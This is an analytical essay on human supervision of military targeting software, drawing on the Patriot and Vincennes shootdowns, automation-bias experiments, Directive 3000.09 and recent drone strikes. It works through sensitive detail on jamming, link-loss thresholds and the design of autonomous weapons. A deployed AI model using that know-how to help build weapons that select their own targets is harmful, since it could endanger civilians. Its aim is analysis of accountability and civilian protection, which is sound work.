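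## The human supervisor as a safeguard

Passing doubtful cases to a supervisor prevents wrongful attacks only if she catches the software's mistakes. On the road in the earlier example, the recogniser flags 19 military and about 20 civilian vehicles a day. Suppose the supervisor reviews every flag and approves 95% of the military vehicles. If she also rejects 90% of the civilian ones, 18 military and about two civilian vehicles remain, so the civilian share falls from about half to 10%. If she rejects only 10% of the civilian ones, about 18 of each remain, and the civilian share is still about half.

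Her approval acts as a further likelihood ratio:

odds after approval = odds after the flag × h/g,

where h is the share of correct flags that she approves and g is the share of false alarms that she approves. For 99% of the approved vehicles on this road to be military, h/g would have to be about 103. With h at 0.95, she could let through fewer than one false alarm in a hundred.

That standard is demanding because the only civilian vehicles the supervisor sees are those the software has already mistaken for military ones. Someone who correctly recognises 99% of all lorries may do much worse with the few that look military.

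### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor needs time, information that the software did not use, authority to refuse, and a workload that lets her pay attention.

How much time a supervisor needs depends on what she can learn in it. Ten more seconds of the same blurred image add little, but she may be able to tell that a lorry is civilian if she sees it stop at a market and unload vegetables in that time. Abraham's sources reported 20-second checks on Lavender's targets. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, however, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think that early reports of decisions made within seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had accepted. On their account, the commanders' threshold mattered more than the length of the check.

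Independent information helps a supervisor catch recognition errors. If the software labels a lorry as a tank and the supervisor sees only the labelled image, the supervisor is judging the same data that led to the error. A different sensor, a flight schedule or a call to a neighbouring unit can reveal a mistake that the image alone might not.

Authority to refuse means that the supervisor's refusal stops the attack, and that she can refuse without expecting punishment if the target turns out to be real.

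A supervisor can receive more flags than she has time to check. If she supervises 20 drones and each flags a target every ten minutes, she receives 120 flags an hour. If a careful check takes two minutes, she can complete only 30. When the weapons need her approval to attack, she misses any real targets among the other 90. When they attack unless she vetoes, they attack all 90 unchecked, including any buses mistaken for tanks.

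Targeting staffs have already shrunk. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System to help find and identify targets, matched the performance of the targeting cell of more than 2,000 people used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the two groups handled equal numbers of targets, each person in the smaller group was responsible for about 100 times as many.

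### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During that invasion, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, and a third friendly aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. Patriot is a ground-based missile system whose software tracks and classifies objects in the air for a crew in a control van. Its task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, it had no general air-defence role, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

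In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, a Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew fired, killing both airmen on board.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, explains why Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Patriot's software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other signs, including the lack of a reply to an identification signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

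The identification signal is part of identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a ground station sends a query and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The battery could send queries in the encrypted Mode 4, but it had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The Tornado's IFF also had a fault, most likely a failed power supply. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during its mission. The cockpit did not warn of some power failures, so the airmen did not know to follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF.

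The Patriot crew queried the track and got no reply. The software had already counted the missing reply as a sign of a missile, so the query was not an independent check. The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a nearby battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

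The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, puts the time at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may count from different moments. The board of inquiry concluded that waiting would have helped, because the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

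*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense". Its officials attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed IFF. The British board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the attack and that the crew had followed their rules. But it also counted the rules, the training, the classification criteria, the battery's isolation and aircraft route planning among the causes.

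On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board says the battery was mistaken for an enemy one. Coyle, a former Pentagon test director, told the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that the pilot probably knew a missile radar was tracking him but may not have known whose it was. Coyle thought the pilot did the right thing, because the battery was, by the newspaper's account, preparing to fire. The pilot's misidentification of the battery may therefore have stopped it from shooting down an aircraft it had misidentified.

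On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings. One Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending.

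The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that they were all seeing the same hostile missile. The command centre ordered two launches, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. Agreement among the three groups was much weaker evidence than three independent identifications, because they were using the same kind of system and had heard one another's conclusions. Central Command's summary did not explain how a plane came to look like a faster missile.

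### What the crews had learned to trust

Patriot batteries shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 of the coalition's roughly 41,000 sorties, but these shootdowns were two of the American batteries' 11 engagements, or 18%. The other nine were against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board estimates that about 60 batteries had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft. With that many chances, even a very low probability of error can produce a fatal mistake.

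The board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but worked poorly in a sky with more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports, from an army briefing, that Patriot officers had concentrated mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to follow other aircraft had declined. According to Hawley, Patriot's culture emphasised "trusting the system without question", and the army's inquiry criticised training that drilled routines instead of judgement.

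Earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but Hawley found that developers had not fully fixed the problem and that operator training did not include the warnings. Without those warnings, crews could hardly serve as a safeguard against the errors. Developers assumed that crews would compensate, but nobody tested whether they could. The army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

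Adding people did not quickly solve the problem. After the war the army tested new software and a larger command centre, meant to give crews a better picture of the airspace. Hawley reports that friendly-fire errors and the conditions that cause them were still far too frequent. The crews' training was again inadequate, which made it hard to judge the new arrangement fairly.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with about 290 people on board, over the Persian Gulf. Unlike the Patriot crews, the ship's crew had information on a display that contradicted what they believed about the aircraft.

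The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes. Aegis, the ship's radar and combat system, showed the aircraft climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor. The aircraft was at 12,950 feet and still climbing when the ship launched its missiles. Several sailors reported or remembered it descending, some to about 7,800 feet. Investigators traced one of these memories to the aircraft's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missiles hit it.

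The error began when a sailor saw an IFF reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced an F-14. Investigators concluded that he had left his query pointed at the airfield as the airliner flew away from it, so the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis recorded only Mode III replies from the airliner, and both civilian and military aircraft can use that mode.

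The sailor who relayed range and altitude then reported that the "F-14" was descending, although his own screen would have shown the opposite. Navy medical specialists suggested that he had unconsciously made the data fit what he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The captain's main adviser on air threats passed on these reports without glancing at the read-out in front of him. The captain's large screens could not show altitude in real time. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him.

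The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. He also had strong reason not to wait, because after an Iraqi missile attack on the USS Stark the year before, the navy had stressed that commanders did not have to be shot at before responding. The USS Sides was about 18 miles away and not fighting the gunboats. That ship's captain saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat, partly because its path would not bring it close to the Sides.

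Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. The head of Central Command thought the last report might have been decisive. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought this unlikely, given the unanswered warnings and the short time left. The investigators wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

The official investigation does not support the stronger claim by Kahn and colleagues that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected that identification. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and a sailor following standing orders had entered the track as "unknown, assumed enemy". The system did provide the correct altitude, course and IFF code, but the crew misread or overlooked them.

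No general instruction about how much to trust the equipment would have helped in both cases, because less trust might have saved the Tornado and more might have saved the airliner. Operators need to know which of a system's outputs are reliable, and in which conditions.

### Experiments on over-reliance

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, which can persist even when other information contradicts the system. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or to overlook a danger because no alarm sounded. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a system's advice despite evidence that it is better than one's own judgement.

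*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task. The researchers recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The researchers also varied how competent and well tested the adviser sounded. The changes show how strongly the advice influenced participants, and accepting wrong advice is evidence of over-reliance.

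People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and the description of the adviser also affected people's responses. A short introductory course could therefore make an operator more likely to over-rely on AI than no course would, although the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

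Military personnel may perform this task differently from the general public, whom Horowitz and Kahn tested partly because they saw no reason to expect a difference. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, completed the same experiment. Horowitz, Kahn and Samotin compared them with 702 members of the original public sample of similar age and education, and found the cadets less prone to automation bias.

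The result is encouraging for military training but doesn't prove that training caused the difference. The cadets were volunteers, 45% of the 529 invited, and they took the survey about two years or more after the public did, by which time many young people had gained experience with AI. The cadets also completed the survey, which took about 12 minutes, without the pressure of a real attack.

Experience is not reliable protection either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a study in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system's advice on mammograms. But it also cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems the automation had not flagged.

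More accurate software can make its supervisor worse at catching errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose that software raises 1,000 false alarms a year and a supervisor catches 80% of them, leaving 200 that lead to wrongful attacks. If an improvement halves the false alarms but the supervisor then catches only 50%, the number of wrongful attacks rises to 250.

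Telling supervisors how reliable the software is should help, but it matters which figures they are given. A supervisor given the error rates of the recogniser on the road might expect nearly every flag to be correct. She would be better prepared if she knew that only about half the flags are correct, and which civilian vehicles cause most of the mistakes.

### Whether machines could do better

People also misidentify targets on their own. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots misidentified two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq as Iraqi, according to the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. An American radar aircraft was on duty to warn and control aircraft in the operation, including the Black Hawks. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super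 Hornet* reports that both aviators ejected safely. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown and a near miss to many problems, some systemic, and describes the added strain of an attack by drones and cruise missiles.

Such cases, like the wartime figures that Trabucco and Heller cite, leave out the correct decisions, so they don't give a human error rate. The Patriot figure of two in 11 has a known denominator, but it measures crews and software together.

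The case for machines is strongest where people fail through fear, fatigue or expectation. The Vincennes incident supports this argument, because the crew expected an F-14 and misreported the aircraft's altitude while the ship's system measured it correctly. But measuring an aircraft's altitude is much easier than deciding what it is and whether it intends to attack. In 2003, the Patriot system's software misclassified two friendly aircraft as missiles.

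A fair comparison would give people and software the same scenes, information and time, and count false alarms and missed targets separately. The result would hold only for similar conditions. Recognition software can lose most of its accuracy in new terrain, so it could be more accurate than soldiers on a test range but less accurate in a neighbouring province.

Even a fair comparison of average error rates can hide which mistakes soldiers and software make. Suppose soldiers make ten mistakes in 1,000 cases, missing eight tanks and attacking two civilian cars, while software makes six, missing one tank and attacking five civilian cars. The software has the lower error rate but attacks more civilian cars.

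Average error rates also don't show how mistakes cluster. Suppose that soldiers and software each mistake 1% of civilian vehicles for military ones, but the software's mistakes all come from misidentifying every lorry of one model. In a town where that model makes up 20% of civilian traffic, the software's false alarm rate rises to 20%, while the soldiers' may stay near 1%. Every drone with that software repeats the mistake until someone notices, but one update can then correct all the drones, whereas an army has to train each new soldier. People's mistakes can cluster too, as when three Patriot teams made the same mistake about the F/A-18.

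For the same reason, a supervisor can be useful even if she is less accurate than the software. Suppose the software wrongly flags 1% of civilian vehicles as targets and she would wrongly accept 5% of all civilian vehicles. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.05% of civilian vehicles, or one in 2,000, get past both. If she accepts every civilian vehicle that the software wrongly flags, the figure stays at 1%. Her review also lowers the detection rate. If she approves 90% of the real targets that the software flags, a rate of 95% falls to about 86%.

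## What a weapon does when it loses contact with its operator

A supervisor can stop a wrongful attack only while in contact with the weapon. The link often fails near the target, when a last check would be most useful, so someone has to decide before launch what the weapon will do if it loses contact.

### How links fail

In open air, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so a drone twice as far from the transmitter receives a quarter of the power.

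Terrain can block the signal altogether. The frequencies that carry drone video travel in nearly straight lines, so hills, buildings and eventually the curve of the Earth get in the way. Over flat ground, the greatest range in kilometres is roughly

D ≈ 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂),

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. If the operator's antenna is 4 metres up and the drone is at 100 metres, the range is about 49 kilometres. With the drone at one metre, it is about 12. A drone diving at a vehicle 20 kilometres from its operator would therefore lose contact about eight metres above the ground, even if nobody interfered with it. Trees and hills would cut it off sooner.

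Jamming means transmitting noise or false signals on the frequencies that the link uses. Jammers are usually placed near whatever they protect, so their advantage grows as the weapon approaches. Suppose a jammer and an operator transmit with equal power, and the drone is one kilometre from the jammer and ten from the operator. The jamming then reaches the drone 100 times as strong as the operator's signal. Radio designers can counter some of this, but a link that fails will tend to fail close to the target. A force's own jammers can also disrupt the link.

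Lack of contact is sometimes deliberate. Radio transmissions reveal the sender's location, so operators may switch off their radios or launch a weapon that has no radio.

A weapon often can't tell whether it has lost contact because of jamming, friendly interference, terrain or an operator who has switched off, because in each case valid messages stop arriving. Strong noise on the channel suggests jamming, but a friendly transmitter can produce it too. The channel goes quiet both when a hill blocks the signal and when the operator switches off. The link can also fail in only one direction. A drone may still receive commands after its video has stopped reaching the operator, who can then order an attack but can't see the target.

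Software usually treats a link as lost when a certain number of routine messages in a row fail to arrive. If the operator's station sends one message a second and one in five goes missing at random, three in a row will go missing about eight times in a 20-minute flight, and a three-second limit would trigger the lost-link policy each time. Ten in a row would go missing in about one flight in 10,000. Real losses come in bursts, for instance when a drone passes behind trees, so even a ten-second limit would trigger the policy much more often. A longer limit causes fewer needless interruptions, but it also lets the weapon act for longer on permission that the operator may be trying to withdraw.

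A lost-link policy therefore has to be acceptable whatever the cause. A rule such as "continue if the silence is deliberate, abort if it is jamming" depends on a distinction that the software can't reliably make.

### Four policies

| Policy | Error that remains | If the scene changes after contact ends |
|---|---|---|
| Abort | Missed targets; harm where the weapon comes down | No attack takes place |
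| Return or wait | Missed or late attacks; friendly forces may mistake the returning weapon for an enemy one | The operator can see the change if contact resumes |
| Continue only to the target a person chose | The person's own misidentification; tracking that slips to another object | The attack goes ahead unless the weapon's sensors detect the change |
| Choose a target within an authorised class and area | All the recogniser's errors; a badly chosen class or area | The weapon may attack something that arrived after contact ended |

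Aborting protects people near the target best, but it also results in the most missed targets. It can still cause harm, because an armed drone has to end up somewhere, and aborting safely is a separate engineering problem.

Many civilian drones return to their launch point when the link fails. A weapon that returns or waits leaves the decision to its operator, who should look at the scene again when contact resumes instead of relying on an earlier approval. A weapon can wait only as long as its fuel or battery lasts, and then it has to follow one of the other policies. Returning requires navigation, which an enemy that jammed the link may also be jamming. A weapon that flies home without a working radio may also look hostile to its own side, as the Tornado with the failed IFF did.

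Under the third policy, the software only has to follow an object that a person has already identified. The TFL-1 module on Ukrainian drones works this way. According to Tan, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could also pursue a selected target after the data link failed. The software can still start tracking the wrong vehicle, and it cannot correct a pilot who marked a civilian lorry.

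Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, fell between the third policy and the fourth. Tan reports that operators selected the target groups on their screens, and that the drones could correct their course after losing the signal, identify and prioritise targets, and detonate on impact. This leaves more decisions to the software than following one marked vehicle does. The danger to civilians was probably still much lower than on a road, because few civilian objects on a military airfield look like a bomber.

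The Harpy follows the fourth policy by design. The Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, is a less certain example. A 2021 United Nations report described its possible use in Libya, without a data connection to an operator, against supply convoys and retreating forces. Some analysts concluded that it had chosen its own targets, but the manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says an operator fully controls its strikes.

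If a piloted drone follows the fourth policy, losing the link turns it from a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. Unless a rule keeps its engagement threshold unchanged, it may also attack on weaker evidence than before, because it can no longer refer doubtful cases to its operator.

### How quickly an approval goes out of date

Suppose an operator has approved a target that is valid with probability p₀ when contact ends. From then on, events that would make the attack wrongful, such as the crew surrendering or civilians climbing aboard, occur at a rate of λ per minute. After t minutes, the probability that the target is still valid is

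p(t) = p₀ · e^(−λt),

which stays above an engagement threshold T for

t = ln(p₀ / T) / λ

minutes. With p₀ = 0.995, T = 0.99 and λ = 0.02, or about one chance in 50 each minute, the approval lasts 15 seconds. For an isolated radar station with λ = 0.0001, it lasts 50 minutes. Continuing to a chosen target can therefore be cautious against the radar and reckless on a busy road.

The operator's approval can remain valid for longer if the weapon's sensors can detect some of the changes that would invalidate it. Software may detect that the target vehicle has driven off or that someone is now standing next to it. It won't detect a ceasefire, a surrender agreed by radio or an order sending friendly troops into the area, because that news reaches only the operator.

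Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to verify targets and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. An operator who has lost contact with the weapon may learn this but be unable to stop the attack. Planners therefore have to take most precautions before launch, when they choose how the weapon will respond to losing contact, where it may operate and how long it may continue alone.

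### What American policy requires

In 2012 the Department of Defense issued the first version of Directive 3000.09, which required developers to design semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", they could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The rule allowed the first three policies and excluded the fourth.

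The rule did not apply to autonomous weapons, which choose targets whether or not the link works. Another clause let three senior officials approve weapons intended for uses outside the standard categories, so the rule was not quite a ban.

The Department of Defense left the rule out of the 2023 version and changed several related clauses:

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must not select and attack new targets | No equivalent rule |
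| Semi-autonomous weapons exempt from senior review | Those that meet the rule above | Those with no mode in which they are intended to work as autonomous weapons |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon cannot keep to the limits | End the attack or "seek" operator input before continuing | End the attack or "obtain" operator input before continuing |
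| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that weapons meet these requirements | Provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Supervised autonomous defence exempt from senior review | Local defence of crewed bases and platforms, but not against people | Also networked defence and the defence of uncrewed vehicles, against equipment only |

The 2023 change from "seek" to "obtain" matters when the link is down. Under the 2012 wording, a weapon that had run out of time could arguably send a request, get no answer and continue the attack. It now needs an answer to continue, so without a link it has to end the attack.

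But this duty depends on the limits of the attack, not on whether the weapon still has contact with its operator. Suppose a commander limits an autonomous weapon to 30 minutes and an area of five square kilometres, and contact fails after ten minutes. The clause requires the weapon to stop when the 30 minutes end, but not before then, as long as it stays within the area and its other limits.

Dropping the lost-link rule made less difference than the table suggests. Under the 2023 text, a drone that developers intend to start choosing targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode and needs senior review. The change matters for drones that would do this only through a fault, because the exemption from review depends on how developers intend the weapon to work. The old rule required developers to design the weapon so that a lost link could not have this result. The 2023 text instead imposes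 a general duty to minimise failures, and lists communications problems and jamming among their causes. A careful developer could arrive at the same design, but a reviewer no longer has a specific clause to check it against.

Human Rights Watch compared the two versions and welcomed the new geographic limit, but it considered "sufficient confidence" weaker than "ensure" and criticised the removal of several references to "control". A Pentagon official said the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgement.

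The 2023 text was probably still in force in early December 2026. The White House's June memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), set a 3 September deadline for updating the directive. No new version has become public, but the department could have issued one without publishing it, and the memorandum also orders a classified annex on sensitive matters. CSIS points out that the directive is now due for review every year, so even a new text may not last long.

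One passage of the memorandum could affect the next version. It requires AI systems for national security to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can monitor or correct a weapon that is out of contact. A strict reading would therefore rule out the fourth policy and perhaps the third, but "as needed" allows a looser reading. The memorandum aims overall to speed up the adoption of AI. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is also preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to reach its first operating stage by October 2027.

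### Flight 752 and a rule that a person broke

On 8 January 2020, an air-defence crew of Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq, and its air-defence crews were expecting retaliation.

Iran's Civil Aviation Organization described the sequence of events in its investigation. The crew had moved their missile unit and failed to realign it with north, so its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from the airport but appeared to be coming towards the city. The operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. He judged the aircraft a threat and fired without waiting for an answer.

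By the same account, the human operator broke a lost-link rule that prohibited operators who could not reach the centre from firing without an order. The head of the Guards' aerospace force said the operator had about ten seconds to decide. Canadian government investigators, who reviewed the evidence because many of the victims had ties to Canada, found no sign of premeditation but considered Iran's explanation incomplete.

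Software could have followed the rule without fear of being hit, which is a reason to build lost-link policies into machines. But it would have worked from the same wrong bearing, and if its developers had programmed it to fire when it could not reach the centre, it might have made the same mistake. The failed link removed the check most likely to expose the error, because the centre could have compared the report with known departures. The isolated Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had also lacked a wider picture of the airspace.

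### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One drone exploded and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August, based on findings by Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarise the investigation.

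The drones were Molniyas, cheap fixed-wing aircraft. According to these summaries, an operator sent one towards a petrol station, where software was to pick the final target. Developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded before it reached the tanks.

Physical evidence supports some of this. Investigators examined wreckage from the drone that killed the three people and from other Molniyas that struck the city. They found cameras and Jetson Orin computers, small modules Nvidia makes for robots and machine vision, but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from photographs. The data on a recovered module were not encrypted, so experts could see stored images of the terrain and examine the code, which they said showed the kinds of object the software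 would attack. The lethal drone had been flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals.

The missing antennas, the radio silence, the computer and the code together support a fairly strong inference that the drone chose its own target. A drone steered through a fibre-optic cable would also have no antenna and send no radio signals. But neither summary mentions a cable, and a piloted drone would have less use for stored terrain images and target-recognition code.

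The details of the last seconds are less certain. Finding code for recognising propane tanks does not establish that the software had detected a tank when the drone crashed. Meduza notes that the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the lethal drone, although it shows modules from two others. All the examiners were Ukrainian, and Ukraine has an obvious interest in the result. Nvidia's confirmation and the journalists' own photographs provide some independent support for the account of the hardware, but not of what the software did.

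Misidentification could have caused the deaths, but nothing published shows that it did. The drone may have recognised a propane tank correctly, or it may not have recognised anything yet. The reported immediate cause is navigation failure. A high engagement threshold would not have prevented that, because a recognition system can identify a propane tank with high confidence while the drone is on course to hit a building.

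**The choice of target** was the first step, and people made it. A petrol station is a civilian object unless it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. One that fuels army vehicles might qualify as a military target, but neither summary reports any military use of this one. Even if it did qualify, the attackers would have had to weigh the advantage against the danger of blowing up propane tanks where civilians were buying fuel. If the station had no military use, the attack would have been unlawful even if the weapon had recognised its target correctly and flown without error.

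Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, uses the case to argue for a treaty. He writes that it is hard to establish who intended the deaths because the operators selected "a target category, not a victim". But according to the published account, they also selected a particular petrol station, and investigators could ask why. His concern applies better to a weapon that searches a large area.

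He also thinks nobody can verify, even after a strike, what a jammed drone saw or targeted. The readable module from Zaporizhzhia suggests this is too strong, although it helped that some of the drones failed to explode. His warning that commanders may escape prosecution is more persuasive. International criminal law generally requires intent, and a commander can say he did not foresee what a weapon would do while nobody was monitoring it.

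It is also debatable whether the drone was autonomous under the American definition. If the operator's chosen station and its tanks count as a "specific target group", the drone attacked only what a person had selected. Either way, a pilot with a working link could have steered around the building or called off the attack on seeing people there, though a pilot determined to hit the station might have done neither.

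The drone apparently never had a link to an operator. Meduza reports that, according to Ukraine, Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Bondar, who co-wrote the CSIS report, called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians.

### The test near Bakhmut

In a test that became public in 2026, Ukraine used a swarm of ten autonomous drones to strike a field near Bakhmut, in the east of the country, killing at least two soldiers. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, writing about two years after the strike, describes it as probably the first time that such drones killed anyone. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets. He said of using the method on a selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead".

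Taken literally, that describes a weapon whose safety depends almost entirely on the choice of area. If it is meant to kill everyone there, the software's ability to distinguish a soldier from a farmer matters little. A field on the front line may contain no civilians, but it can contain wounded soldiers or soldiers trying to surrender, whom the law protects. However, a maker's boast is poor evidence of how the software worked, and the software may have been more selective than he made it sound.

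The deaths show that the drones could find and hit people without a pilot, but reveal little about how reliably the drones could do so, because the account omits what the other drones hit, how many people were in the field and whether the software rejected anyone. Ukraine has continued such work. According to Meduza, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said its forces were testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently.

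### Would jamming become a complete defence?

The main objection to aborting when contact is lost is that an enemy who knows the policy needs only a jammer to stop the weapon. A cheap transmitter beside every command post would turn away expensive weapons, and the more cautious army would lose. The objection is strong for drones that need their pilots until impact, which is why Ukrainian engineers developed terminal guidance.

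If the operator can choose the target before the drone reaches the jamming, this largely overcomes the objection for buildings, radars and parked aircraft, but only partly for moving vehicles. Suppose a jammer blocks the link within two kilometres of a target and the drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour. The drone then flies the last 72 seconds without contact. In that time, the probability of a valid target stays at 0.995 to three decimal places for the isolated radar station, but falls from 0.995 to about 0.97 for the vehicle on the busy road, below the 0.99 threshold. The operator must also be able to identify the target from two kilometres away, where a small camera may show it as only a few pixels.

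Fibre-optic links avoid radio jamming. The drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies, and the pilot keeps a clear picture until the last moment. Both sides in Ukraine use such drones in large numbers. The cable adds weight and limits the range. It also ties each drone to one control station, which makes it awkward for large swarms. The cable can snag or break, so these drones also need a policy for lost contact.

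Armies could also let a weapon choose its own targets, but only in a narrow area where nearly every object of the authorised class is lawful to attack. Where half the vehicles are military, the first recogniser from the road example is right about 99% of the time when it identifies a vehicle as military. If civilians flee into the area after contact ends, until only one vehicle in ten is military, that falls to about 91%, and nobody can tell the weapon to stop. The option is better suited to attacking warships on the open sea, where civilians are less likely to arrive in numbers. Zaporizhzhia shows that restricting a weapon to a small area does not protect civilians if the area is a civilian one.

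The loss from an abort rule depends on the recogniser's accuracy. Suppose jamming cuts off 60 drones before their operators have chosen targets, and each drone then finds one object that its software classifies as military. As before, a wrongful attack counts as 99 times as bad as a missed target.

| Chance that each report is right | Cost if all 60 abort | Cost if all 60 attack |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | 55 | 535 |
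| 99.5% | 60 | 30 |

With the weaker recogniser, aborting is about ten times better than attacking, even though the jammer defeats every drone. The objection is correct for the stronger recogniser, where attacking is better, but a force being jammed can rarely be sure that the 99.5% figure is accurate.

A jammer reveals its position when it transmits, and it has no effect on weapons that need no link, such as ordinary artillery shells. If drones instead chose their own targets whenever they lost contact, cities would have a reason not to defend themselves by jamming, because it might put their residents in greater danger.

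The objection therefore justifies letting a weapon continue to a target that a person chose before the link failed, for as long as that approval remains reliable, but for most targets it does not justify letting the weapon choose new ones.

### A gun that protects a crew

Holding fire is normally the fail-safe state, the least harmful one available after a fault. A gun that defends a ship against missiles may have no such state. If it loses a data connection, ceasing fire leaves the ship exposed to an incoming missile, but continuing to fire risks shooting down an airliner.

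No default suits every case, because the threshold formula depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that a ship's radar tracks an object that is either a missile or an airliner carrying 290 people. If a missile would kill 290 of the crew, the two mistakes are equally bad and the threshold is 0.5. If it would kill 30, the threshold is 290 / (290 + 30), or about 0.91. This is only an illustration, since it counts every life equally and assumes that the gun never misses. But in both cases it would be wrong to do nothing unless the object was at least 99.8% certain to be a missile.

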